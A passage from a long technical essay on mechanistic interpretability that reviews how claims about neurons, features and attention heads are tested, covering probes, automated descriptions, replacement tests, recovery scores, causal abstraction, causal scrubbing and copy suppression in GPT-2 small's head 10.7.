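Selectivity can still be some guide to which neurons affect a model's predictions. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines neurons that distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word such as "match". In models with up to 345 million parameters, ablating these neurons changed the predictions three to five times as much as ablating comparable groups. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was between 1.2 and 2.1. The changes were small in absolute terms at every model size.

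Part of the difficulty may be in measuring importance. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scored single neurons by their importance for reasoning on each half of a dataset. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.059, compared with 0.781 for groups of about 100 neurons. A score this unstable cannot correlate strongly with anything, including selectivity. If importance was similarly hard to measure in Morcos and colleagues' networks, noise might explain their correlation of 0.095, but probably not the one of −0.428.

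The 2018 finding has held up as a warning against inferring importance from selectivity, but not as a general claim that selective neurons are unimportant. It also has less recent support than citations suggest. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Dipani and Ratan Murty alongside Morcos and colleagues on this point. But Dipani and Ratan Murty removed selective units and found that the remaining ones could still predict brain responses. They did not test whether the networks got worse at their own tasks.

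### The sentences that excite a neuron most

Unlike selectivity scores, top-activating examples do not require anyone to choose the classes in advance. The researcher runs a large collection of text through the model, takes the ten or twenty passages where a component is most active, and looks for what they have in common. The result supports a claim about the component's highest activations on that collection, but researchers have often treated it as the component's meaning.

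*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that a description of when a neuron is active can fit one dataset but not others. It examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated the neuron asked about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking out documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie.

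To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences from four collections. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, but for only 4 of 29 random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. However, they did not carry over from one collection to another, and each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four.

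Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of all the neurons. Both annotators found a pattern for 27 of the 33 directions. A clear pattern is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit, since most of the random directions had one too.

The proposed explanation is partly geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and each collection occupies its own region of the space, so a simple classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and similar to each other. In another collection, the furthest sentences are in a different part of the space and are of a different kind. Some patterns held more widely. The frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 27.0% of word–neuron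 pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages, but for only 7.4% in both.

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, which is now an old model, and looked mainly at its last layer. Researchers have since largely moved from neurons to learned features, and many also sample examples at lower levels of activation. But the post *automating interpretability with agents 2*, which examines explanations of 50 features, finds that automated methods still produce descriptions that are too narrow or too broad, because they rely on top examples and don't look for cases that might refute the description.

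### Information that a probe can find

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a model's activations. A researcher labels each activation, for example by whether the subject of the sentence is singular, then trains the probe on some of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. The simplest kind computes w · x + b, where x is the activation vector and w and b are learned in training, and predicts that the property is present if the result is positive.

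High probe accuracy shows that a classifier of that type can extract the information from the activations. A probe can find information that no single neuron shows. Hu and colleagues describe work on the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode task details after excluding every individually selective neuron.

A probe's accuracy does not show that the model extracts the same information as the probe. The averaging neuron from the toy case has an activation of 0, 0.5 or 1, so a probe with two thresholds can detect whether exactly one of the two properties is present. But if the only later component that reads the neuron responds just to whether its activation exceeds 0.25, then 0.5 and 1 have the same effect, and the neuron's distinction between one property and two never affects the output.

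Two 2021 papers reported this gap in real language models. According to Hu and colleagues, Abhilasha Ravichander's team showed that models can encode linguistic properties they do not need for the task they were trained on, and Yanai Elazar's team showed that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the information matters to the model's behaviour. Similarly, researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

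Good practice now is to follow a successful probe with an intervention. For example, one can remove the direction that the probe reads:

x′ = x − ((w · x) / ‖w‖²) w

Since w · x′ is zero for every input, the original probe can no longer tell the inputs apart. If the model's behaviour does not change, the model probably wasn't using the information in that direction. The same information may still be encoded elsewhere, so the experimenter trains a new probe on x′ and repeats the procedure until probes fail. A change in behaviour doesn't prove that the model was using the information, because the same direction may carry other information.

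### Descriptions written by other models

Reading examples by hand is too slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the process by giving GPT-4 texts that activated a neuron in GPT-2 and asking for a short description. They scored each description by having a model use it to predict the neuron's activations on other text, then comparing the predictions with the real values. A good score is evidence that the description predicts when the neuron is active on text of that kind.

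Neither the description nor the score covers the neuron's effect on the output. Jing Huang and colleagues tested that effect in the same year and found that the neurons lacked causal influence on the concepts in their descriptions, according to *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025). A neuron described as "plants" might be active whenever plants come up without affecting what the model writes about them.

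GPT-4 and GPT-2 are long out of date, but the method is still in use. Public databases such as Neuronpedia now contain similar descriptions for large numbers of learned features. Transluce, a research group, added a step that generates several descriptions of each neuron and keeps the one that best predicts its activations. This step still improves only the description of what activates the neuron.

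### Describing the output as well

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a description should also include what a feature makes the model more likely to write. In one of their examples, a feature is active mainly on sentences about business and finance but promotes the concept of war. Either fact alone would be misleading, but together they suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

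They propose two ways to obtain the output half. VocabProj takes the vector v that the feature adds to the stream, applies the model's final rescaling and multiplies by the matrix W_U of stored output vectors:

w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a language model writes a description based on the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The method needs only one matrix multiplication and no input text, but it estimates only the feature's direct effect on the output. TokenChange holds the feature at a high value while the model reads 32 short random passages, and records which tokens' logits change most. This includes effects through later layers, but it forces the feature to a level it may seldom reach by itself.

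To compare these methods with top-activating examples, Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled about 12,000 features and neurons from four models, including GPT-2 small. They tested each description in two ways:

- **Input:** A language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description, and five that should not. The description passed if the average activation was higher for the former.
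- **Output:** The experimenters amplified the feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. A judge model saw the three sets of continuations and had to pick the one that matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Descriptions based on top-activating examples generally did better on the input test, and output-centric ones did better on the output test, often by up to 15–30%. Combining the methods worked best overall. For Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, this beat the best single method by 6–10% on both tests.

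On the output test, descriptions of features in the residual stream reached only about 66%, and those of features in the layers of neurons only 45–50%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test fairly noisy. The input test is lenient, since a description can pass by a tiny margin. Output-centric descriptions depend on the vocabulary, so they suit a feature that promotes words about war better than one that tracks a position in the text.

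In a sample of 100 features whose descriptions passed both tests, the input and output descriptions were similar for 41. For 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the output description was more general than the input description. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. Someone who knows only what activates a feature can therefore often guess roughly what it promotes, but cannot tell which guesses are right.

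The output methods also showed that a feature's firing rate on a dataset can be misleading. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma-2 that Neuronpedia listed as dead and used the output descriptions and tokens to write prompts that might activate them. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in the layers of neurons. For most of the activated features, a start-of-text marker and a single well-chosen token were enough. These features had seemed dead only because the dataset lacked the right inputs.

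A description of both when a component is active and how it affects the output comes closer to a functional claim than an activation record does. But "Active in business text and promotes war" still leaves out how much the output changes for a given activation and how the component behaves on inputs between the clear cases.

### A chip whose functions were known

In a brain or a language model, researchers usually cannot check an interpretation against the truth. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) therefore applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in early computers such as the Apple I. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed all its connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate its 3,510 transistors. They treated three video games, Donkey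 Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports a lesion study that disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each of three video games still produced its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of 1,565 others had no effect. Another 186 each stopped only one game, even though the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game. The lesions showed which transistors each game needed, but not why it needed them.

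The complete wiring diagram made the simulation possible. An algorithm that grouped transistors by their connections also found some real structure, including transistors that store values in time with the chip's clock and others that mostly invert a signal. It did not find the organisation an engineer would describe, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to a unit that adds them.

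Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a neuron firing. Some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, but none of the five they examined was directly related to that brightness. The tuning probably arose because different stages of a game differ in both brightness and processing. Average activity within regions of the chip also showed rhythms much like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation.

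Other analyses of activity did better. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, some matched the clock and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. They also tested whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another. This test correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers, influence the accumulator, which collects results, but in one game it missed the influence in the opposite direction. The findings are true, but together they do not explain how the processor works.

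Benster notes in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* that the study was controversial. The obvious objection is that brains differ from processors: neurons are slower and noisier than transistors, work in parallel and have far more inputs, and evolution produced them, not a small team of engineers. *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena* (2024) says that networks of transistors and networks of neurons bear no resemblance to each other, but still asks whether the techniques for understanding electronics could help with brains. A method might also work better on a brain than on a chip because neighbouring neurons tend to do related things, which makes tuning a better clue to function.

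Jonas and Kording accept most of these differences but see little reason to think that the methods would work better on a brain. The chip should be the easier case, because it is smaller, has only one type of transistor and lets researchers run any experiment. They also doubt that brain areas are as uniform as the objection requires, since neighbouring cells in the visual cortex can respond very differently.

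The critics are right to question how far the result generalises, because one chip cannot show how often the methods fail on brains or language models. Language models are like brains in that they are produced by learning, and like the chip in that researchers can record and change everything in them. But a single system whose workings are known is enough to show that accurate measurements of tuning, wiring and lesion effects can still lead researchers to infer the wrong functions.

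Jonas and Kording concede that their choice of behaviours was a weakness. Starting up a video game uses many parts of the processor at once. They think the lesions would have been much more informative if the chip had performed the same arithmetic operation at every step. It would have helped even more to know what to look for, since someone who already suspected that processors contain adders could have searched for one. By one standard they discuss, we understand a part when we can describe its inputs, transformation and outputs so accurately that a synthetic component could replace it.

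## How a functional claim is stated and tested

A researcher can test a claim about an attention head's function by replacing the head with a few lines of code that do what the claim describes. If the claim is that the head copies the name it attends to, the researcher can remove the head, compute the copied name by other means, add the result to the residual stream and check whether the model behaves as before. The claim therefore has to be exact enough for someone to write that code.

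### What the claim must contain

Mechanistic Validity expresses a functional claim as an approximate equation. What the component adds to the residual stream should approximately equal the result of applying a proposed operation to what the component reads. To test this, one needs to know the input variables, the operation, the output variables and the range of inputs over which the equation should hold.

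For a copying head, the claim might be that on English sentences about one person giving something to another, the head adds

k Σ_j a_ij u_j

to the stream at position i. Here u_j is the model's stored output vector for the token at position j, and k is a constant that the researcher estimates. The tokens and the attention weights a_ij are the input variables, the added vector is the output variable, and the operation is a weighted sum.

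"Name head", by contrast, is only a label. It would fit a head that copies names, suppresses them or merely attends to them, so hardly any observation could count against it. The operation "adds the attended token's direction to the final prediction" gives numerical predictions. If the stored vectors have length 1, the scaling factor k is 5 and the attention weight on "Mary" is 0.8, Mary's logit should rise by 4, ignoring the other positions and the model's rescaling. The operation also has a consequence that the label doesn't suggest. If the vectors for "Mary" and "Maria" have a dot product of 0.3, Maria's logit should rise by 1.2, even though "Maria" isn't in the sentence.

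A claim that treats a head's attention weights as inputs doesn't explain which tokens the head attends to. A complete claim also needs a rule for the weights, such as that the head attends mostly to a name that has occurred only once. Researchers can test the rule for the weights and the rule for the head's output separately, but they should say which one they have tested.

Researchers need to state which inputs a claim covers before testing it. Otherwise, if the claim fails on computer code, they can reply that it was only meant to cover English.

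### Three kinds of evidence

Mechanistic Validity asks for a specified operation, correct predictions on held-out inputs and a successful replacement test.

Researchers often infer a head's operation from its weights. For example, they can multiply the vectors for a few hundred names by W_OV and check whether each result favours the same name in the output. This shows what the head would write if it attended to each name.

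A description worked out from sentences about John and Mary may depend on some peculiarity of those sentences. The next step is to compare the operation's predictions with the head's output on text that wasn't used to find the operation. For a head first studied on indirect objects, Mechanistic Validity suggests verb-agreement prompts or random text. If the claim covers only sentences about giving, new names and sentence patterns would be a fairer test.

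The replacement test puts the proposed operation in the head's place and measures the effect on the model's final predictions. This test is needed even if the operation predicts the head's output accurately, because that output is a vector of 768 numbers and later layers may use only a small part of it. An operation could account for 95% of the variation in the vector and miss the 5% that affects the model's answer. It could also get much of the vector wrong without affecting the answer, if later layers don't use that part.

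Mechanistic Validity also recommends checking whether a simpler operation would do as well, but treats this as optional. It is less consistent about the replacement test. Its page on interpretive validity accepts an ablation and a suitable W_OV as enough to claim that head 9.9 performs a copying operation. Requiring the replacement test is better, because W_OV shows what a head can write and ablation shows that something about the head matters, but neither shows that the head matters because it copies.

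### The recovery score

To score a replacement test, one can compare the damage done by the replacement with the damage done by removing the head's information altogether. The study of copy suppression in head 10.7 used a score of this kind:

R = 1 − D(h)/D(0)

D(h) is the average divergence between the intact model's output and its output when the hypothesised operation h replaces the component. D(0) is the same average when the component is mean-ablated instead. The usual measure of divergence at one position is Σ_t p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)), where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities the intact and altered models give to token t. The divergence is zero when both models give every token the same probability.

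Suppose mean ablation produces an average divergence of 0.10 and the hypothesised operation produces 0.023. Then R = 1 − 0.023/0.10 = 0.77, so the operation avoids 77% of the damage. A perfect replacement scores 1, an operation that does only as well as the head's average output scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

The same 0.77 could come from these invented results:

| Positions in the text | D(0) | D(h) | R |
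|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of positions | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| The other 5% | 0.10 | 0.27 | −1.70 |
| All positions | 0.10 | 0.023 | 0.77 |

At one position in twenty, the operation does far more harm than removing the head's information. The head presumably does something else there, which the average doesn't show. Researchers should therefore report the score separately for different kinds of text and look at the positions with the largest errors.

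The score also depends on the baseline. If zero ablation gave an average divergence of 0.20 instead of 0.10, using it for D(0) would raise R to 0.885 even though the description hadn't improved. Self-repair can distort both averages, since later components may compensate for a bad replacement as well as for an ablation.

It also matters how much of the original head remains in the replacement. If the experimenters keep the head's real attention weights and replace only W_OV, a high score supports the claim about what the head writes, but it is not evidence about how the head's attention weights are computed.

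### From causal relevance to causal role

Even if one operation gets a good recovery score, a different operation might score just as well. Hu and colleagues describe a related problem, the gap between causal relevance, which an ablation can establish, and causal role, meaning what the component does.

To close the gap, they recommend first stating the operation, then using it to predict where and when an intervention will have an effect, which later quantities will change and how, and which will stay roughly the same. Interventions are most useful when rival accounts lead to different predictions about their effects.

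Three possible accounts of a head that normally attends to "Mary" are that it copies whatever token it attends to, that it copies the token only if it is a name, and that it passes the token's position to a later head that does the copying.

| Intervention | Copies any token | Copies only names | Passes on a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the head | Mary's logit falls | Mary's logit falls | Mary's logit falls |
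| Force the head to attend to "store" | Logit of "store" rises | Logit of "store" does not rise | Logit of "store" rises |
| Ablate the head but hold later components at their original outputs | Mary's logit falls | Mary's logit falls | Mary's logit stays the same |

The other two interventions together identify one of the accounts, whereas repeating the ablation, even on a million sentences, would not help to choose between them. But if the head never attends to "store" unless forced to, the result of forcing it falls outside the range the claim covers. Within that range, a head that copies any token behaves the same as one that copies only names.

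Hu and colleagues give an example of this reasoning from research on mice, though they use it to show how parts are organised. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of an area of its motor cortex are active in a way that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, both might maintain it redundantly, or each might depend on the other. In 2016, Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, and its activity quickly returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. So either side can maintain the activity, and the connection between them lets one restore the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown where the restored activity came from.

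### Ranking claims by causal strength

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions. Associational claims describe what goes together. Interventional claims describe what happens, usually on average, when someone changes something. Counterfactual claims describe what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) had already applied this ranking to interpretability and placed most traditional methods at the lowest level.

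Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with a model that refuses some requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, this supports only the associational claim that information about refusals can be decoded from that layer.

If changing the layer's activations makes the model refuse more often, the change affects refusal under the conditions tested. This does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, and the change may not work against new ways of tricking the model. A counterfactual claim might be that a particular change would have made the model refuse one harmful request that it fulfilled. Without further assumptions, that claim does not apply to other requests.

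In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims and compared the strength of the wording with the strength of the method. For roughly half, readers could take the wording to mean more than the evidence supported. The result depends on how one ranks verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers use in different ways. Joshi and colleagues call these mismatches potential gaps and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

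A functional claim has consequences at all three levels. If a head adds 4 to the logit of the name it attends to, then its output should correlate with that name, and redirecting its attention should change which logit rises. On a single run where the head attended to Mary, Mary's logit would have been lower without the head. The recovery score is interventional evidence because it averages the effects of a replacement over many inputs.

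When a change to a network is fully specified, Joshi and colleagues seem too pessimistic in considering counterfactual evidence exceptionally hard to obtain. A researcher can run a model twice on the same prompt and change a single activation in the second run, whereas a doctor cannot give the same patient both a drug and no drug on the same day. Such evidence is harder to obtain for a claim about a concept such as refusal, because someone first has to establish which change in the activations counts as a change in that concept. Joshi and colleagues leave open when activation patching gives the counterfactual answer.

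Even evidence at the right level may fit several answers. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up.

### Interchange interventions

Activation patching tests a hypothesis when the researcher predicts the result of each patch. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines an *interchange intervention* as running a network on a base input while fixing some of its activations to their values on a source input. The researcher makes the corresponding swap in a proposed algorithm and checks whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer. The proportion of swaps on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

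In one worked example, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair and then compares the two results.

The base input is pentagon–pentagon and triangle–square. Its left pair matches and its right pair does not, so the algorithm answers "false". The source input is square–pentagon and triangle–triangle. Only its right pair matches, so the answer is again "false". If the algorithm runs on the base input but takes the result for the right pair from the source, both results are "matches" and the answer becomes "true". If certain neurons hold the result for the right pair, copying their activations from the source run into the base run should also make the network answer "true", although it answered "false" on both inputs.

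Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to work this way, with four neurons for each pair. Its output matched the algorithm's on all 81 inputs and after every swap of one or both intermediate results. When the two match under all the relevant interventions, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, a simpler causal model of it. Geiger and colleagues show that activation patching, path patching, ablation and several other methods can be described in these terms.

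Interchange interventions move real activations from one run to another, so unlike the replacement test, they don't require writing down the exact vector a component should produce. But using real activations also makes them weaker evidence about the operation the component performs. A successful swap shows that the activations carry the right information and that the rest of the network uses it as predicted, but not how the component computed it.

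### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022) tests a whole explanation at once by making every swap of activations between inputs that should be harmless if the explanation is correct. Suppose one part of a network only registers whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. The method can then replace that part's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since both 5 and 8 are greater than 3. Anything supposedly irrelevant gets its value from a random input. The procedure works backwards from the output, making such swaps at every step, and then measures how much of the model's performance remains.

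Redwood Research applied this to a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. Its explanation attributed the decision mainly to three attention heads. According to the explanation, two heads check that there are as many opening as closing parentheses and that the sequence starts with an opening one, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. Redwood scored the explanation on a scale where 100% is the intact model's performance and 0% is its performance with randomly shuffled labels. The explanation scored 88% when it included details of how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it included details of the third head instead, and 72% when it included both.

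A vague explanation can outscore a more specific one because the specific one permits more swaps, each of which can expose an error. A fair comparison therefore needs explanations of similar detail. The simple two-head account of induction recovered only 35%, or 86% with additional paths.

A high score can also be misleading. If two properties always occur together in the data, the method cannot distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. An explanation can even score higher by leaving something out. Someone who ignores heads 10.7 and 11.10, which make the right name less likely, may overestimate how much of the model's success the name movers explain. The inputs used in a swap must also match exactly on the relevant property, which makes it hard to test a component that responds to a continuous property.

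Researchers have not used the method widely. Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, later wrote that it makes explanations look bad because they are unimpressive, and that its results led the group to give up interpretability research within months. In another comment, the team admitted being confused about how to interpret the scores. Both comments are about explanations of whole behaviours, and a claim about one head over a stated range is much less ambitious.

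### An algorithm in a random network

An interchange intervention requires choosing where in the activations each variable of the algorithm is. In the network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, separate groups of neurons held the two intermediate results, but in a trained network a variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore train an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates between two runs, convert the result back into activations and let the network continue. The map is usually linear, so training it means looking for particular directions in the activations.

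Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on this map, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that performs it. The proof has four further assumptions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
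- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, a sufficiently complex map can recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variables from it and, after a swap, produce activations that make the rest of the network give the required answer. This means the map itself is carrying out the algorithm.

In addition to the theorem, Sutter and colleagues ran tests on networks that could not do the task. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm for indirect object identification had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the two names. With a complex non-linear map, accuracy was 100% even for models with random, untrained weights. For the largest model, an eight-layer map gave near-perfect results throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after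 about 3,000 steps.

The same pattern appeared in a small network that compared two pairs of vectors. With linear maps, accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network held the intermediate results. With a non-linear map, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. The most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy in untrained versions of the network.

However, the map that had aligned so well did badly when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data. This suggests that it had partly memorised the names, and Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be central to such analyses.

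The result most weakens claims that a component holds some variable in an unspecified form. It weakens a claim much less when the claim states the component's operation in advance, such as k Σ_j a_ij u_j, because there is no flexible map to train. Even so, a researcher could replace a head with a large neural network trained to preserve the model's output, get a high recovery score, and learn very little about the head.

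### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations of a network pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

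One study found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. It then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, whose values were consistent with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 such interpretations, for a total of about 45,500.

One neuron can have two interpretations, depending on which activations count as "true". Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, about 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron is an AND gate if the threshold for "true" is 0.75, and an OR gate if it is 0.25. The choice of threshold affects the interpretation of neurons that receive its output, and more than one consistent set of choices may be possible.

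Méloux and colleagues also started from the algorithm. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler gates. For example, an algorithm can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check separately for "A but not B" and "B but not A". They tested two such algorithms and found 159 ways to align them with the network at 100% interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

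The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

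These counts probably exaggerate the difficulty for language models. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so getting all of them right is a weak test of an explanation. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, though many researchers would consider some of these minor variants. But they are right that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models needs to show why.

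*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites a similar conflict in ordinary research. Two papers, one by Bilal Chughtai and colleagues and the other by Dashiell Stander and colleagues, gave seemingly valid explanations of the same model on the same algorithmic task, but the mechanisms they proposed were inconsistent.

For a single component, the uncertainty is mainly about its contextual description. The neuron that can be either an AND or an OR gate has only one isolated description, since its weights determine its activation for every input. Finding out whether 0.5 counts as true or false in the rest of the network requires looking at the components that take the neuron's activation as input.

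### Three replies

One reply is to restrict the mapping. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps if there is reason to believe the network encodes the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no accepted rule for doing so. In the experiments on indirect objects, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely than the accuracy of complex maps did. But linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so even a linear map may learn some of the task.

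A general preference for simplicity is not enough to single out one explanation either. In the XOR networks, choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that an explanation should lose to an entirely different one because it uses one more neuron. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving out any component.

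Another reply is to require several kinds of evidence. Under Mechanistic Validity, the weights, the interventions and the analysis of what the activations represent must all support the same account. Researchers must also test at least one alternative circuit and one alternative interpretation, and report any they cannot rule out. According to the site, no published paper in the field states how many other circuits performed about as well as the one it presents.

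Ayonrinde and Jaburi add criteria from the philosophy of science, including simplicity, success on new data and being "hard to vary". An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would improve its fit to the data by more than the change adds in complexity. Suppose a copying account fails at 5% of positions. A researcher could raise its average score by adding a special rule for each failure, but the account would become much longer and probably wouldn't do better on new text. A single added rule that covered all of these failures, and others in new text, would be a real improvement.

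The most permissive response is to accept any explanation that lets us predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for judging interpretability by success on practical test tasks, and Shlegeris now recommends something similar.

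Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is evidence about new situations only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. Probes built on learned features, for instance, have failed when the data changed. This objection is strongest when nobody has said where the explanation should hold. If two operations give the same results for every input and intervention in a stated range, a researcher working only within that range can use either. A researcher who wants to extend the claim from sentences about giving to computer code has to find and test an input on which the two operations differ.

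## An attention head and three kinds of neuron described by what they do

In the indirect object task, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small makes the right name less likely, so Wang and colleagues called it a "negative" name mover. Other researchers had found "anti-induction" heads, which lower the logit of the token that an induction head would raise. These findings showed where such heads affect the output and in which direction, but not why training would produce heads that make right answers less likely.

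In *Copy Suppression* (2023), Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and colleagues offered an explanation of head 10.7 based on its behavior on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers predict "love", because words that have just occurred often occur again. At "and", head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In general, when earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. In the indirect object task, the token that earlier layers copy from the text is the right answer, so the same operation makes the model less likely to give it.

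### Four kinds of claim about head 10.7

McDougall and colleagues first measured how much the head affects the model's predictions on web text. The model's average loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 3.03. Mean-ablating the head's direct contribution to the output raised the loss by 0.0102, and ablating only its routes through later components raised it by 0.0016. Both effects are small, partly because the head worsens predictions at almost as many positions as it improves them. But most of the effect is direct, so an account of what the head writes to the output would cover most of what it does.

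The connections between heads are clearest in the indirect object task. Normally head 10.7 attends much more to the right name than to the repeated one. When the experimenters replaced the name movers' signal to it with one from sentences about three different people, the average difference in attention fell to 0.08. The weights are consistent with this. The experimenters used them to rank 141 names by how much a later head would attend to each after a name mover had copied one of them. The copied name typically ranked first for head 10.7, but 136th or lower for backup heads such as 10.2, 10.10 and 11.2, so the backup heads avoid names that have already been copied. This difference explains how both kinds of head contribute to self-repair when the name movers are removed.

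To describe when the head is useful, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of positions where it reduced the loss most, which account for half of its benefit. They counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- A token already in the text was among the model's ten likeliest predictions just before the head.
- That token was one of the two to which the head attended most.
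- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

About 80% of the sampled cases met all three conditions. In one, the text says that Adobe users "picked easy-to-guess", and the head suppresses a second "Adobe" as the next word, which makes the correct word, "passwords", more likely.

This comes close to a functional claim, but it covers only the positions where the head helps most. It also doesn't show that the attention and the suppression follow from the head's weights.

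### What the weights show

From the OV weights, one can calculate for every token in the vocabulary how much the head would change each logit if it attended only to that token. Let E be the matrix of token vectors after the first layer of neurons, which is roughly how GPT-2 small identifies tokens in later layers. The changes are then the entries of

W_U W_OV E

with one column for each attended token. If the head suppresses what it attends to, the entry for the token itself should be among the most negative in its column. For 84.70% of tokens it was among the ten most negative, out of about 50,000. The exceptions included many function words, such as "of" and "the".

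Results on real text were similar. When the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases. In 42% of cases the attended token was in the top ten but not first, and the most suppressed token was then usually closely related to it. For example, when the head attended to "prisons", it suppressed "prison" most. The description "lowers the logit of the attended token" is therefore slightly too narrow, and McDougall and colleagues suggest calling the operation *semantic* copy suppression.

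The corresponding calculation for the QK weights compares a query with the keys of all tokens. The query is a token's output vector, as if the model were predicting only that token. For 95.72% of tokens, the best-matching key was the token's own.

A head that only attends to repetitions of the current token might also pass this test, because GPT-2 small uses the same stored vectors to read tokens in and to score them at the end. As a control, the experimenters replaced the query with the vector that represents a token when it is the current one. The matching key then typically ranked only about 80th. Head 3.0, which does attend to duplicates of the current token, showed the opposite pattern, with a typical rank of 2 for the current token and about 1,900 for a predicted one. So head 10.7 responds to the token the model is about to predict rather than the one it has just read.

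### Keeping only copy suppression

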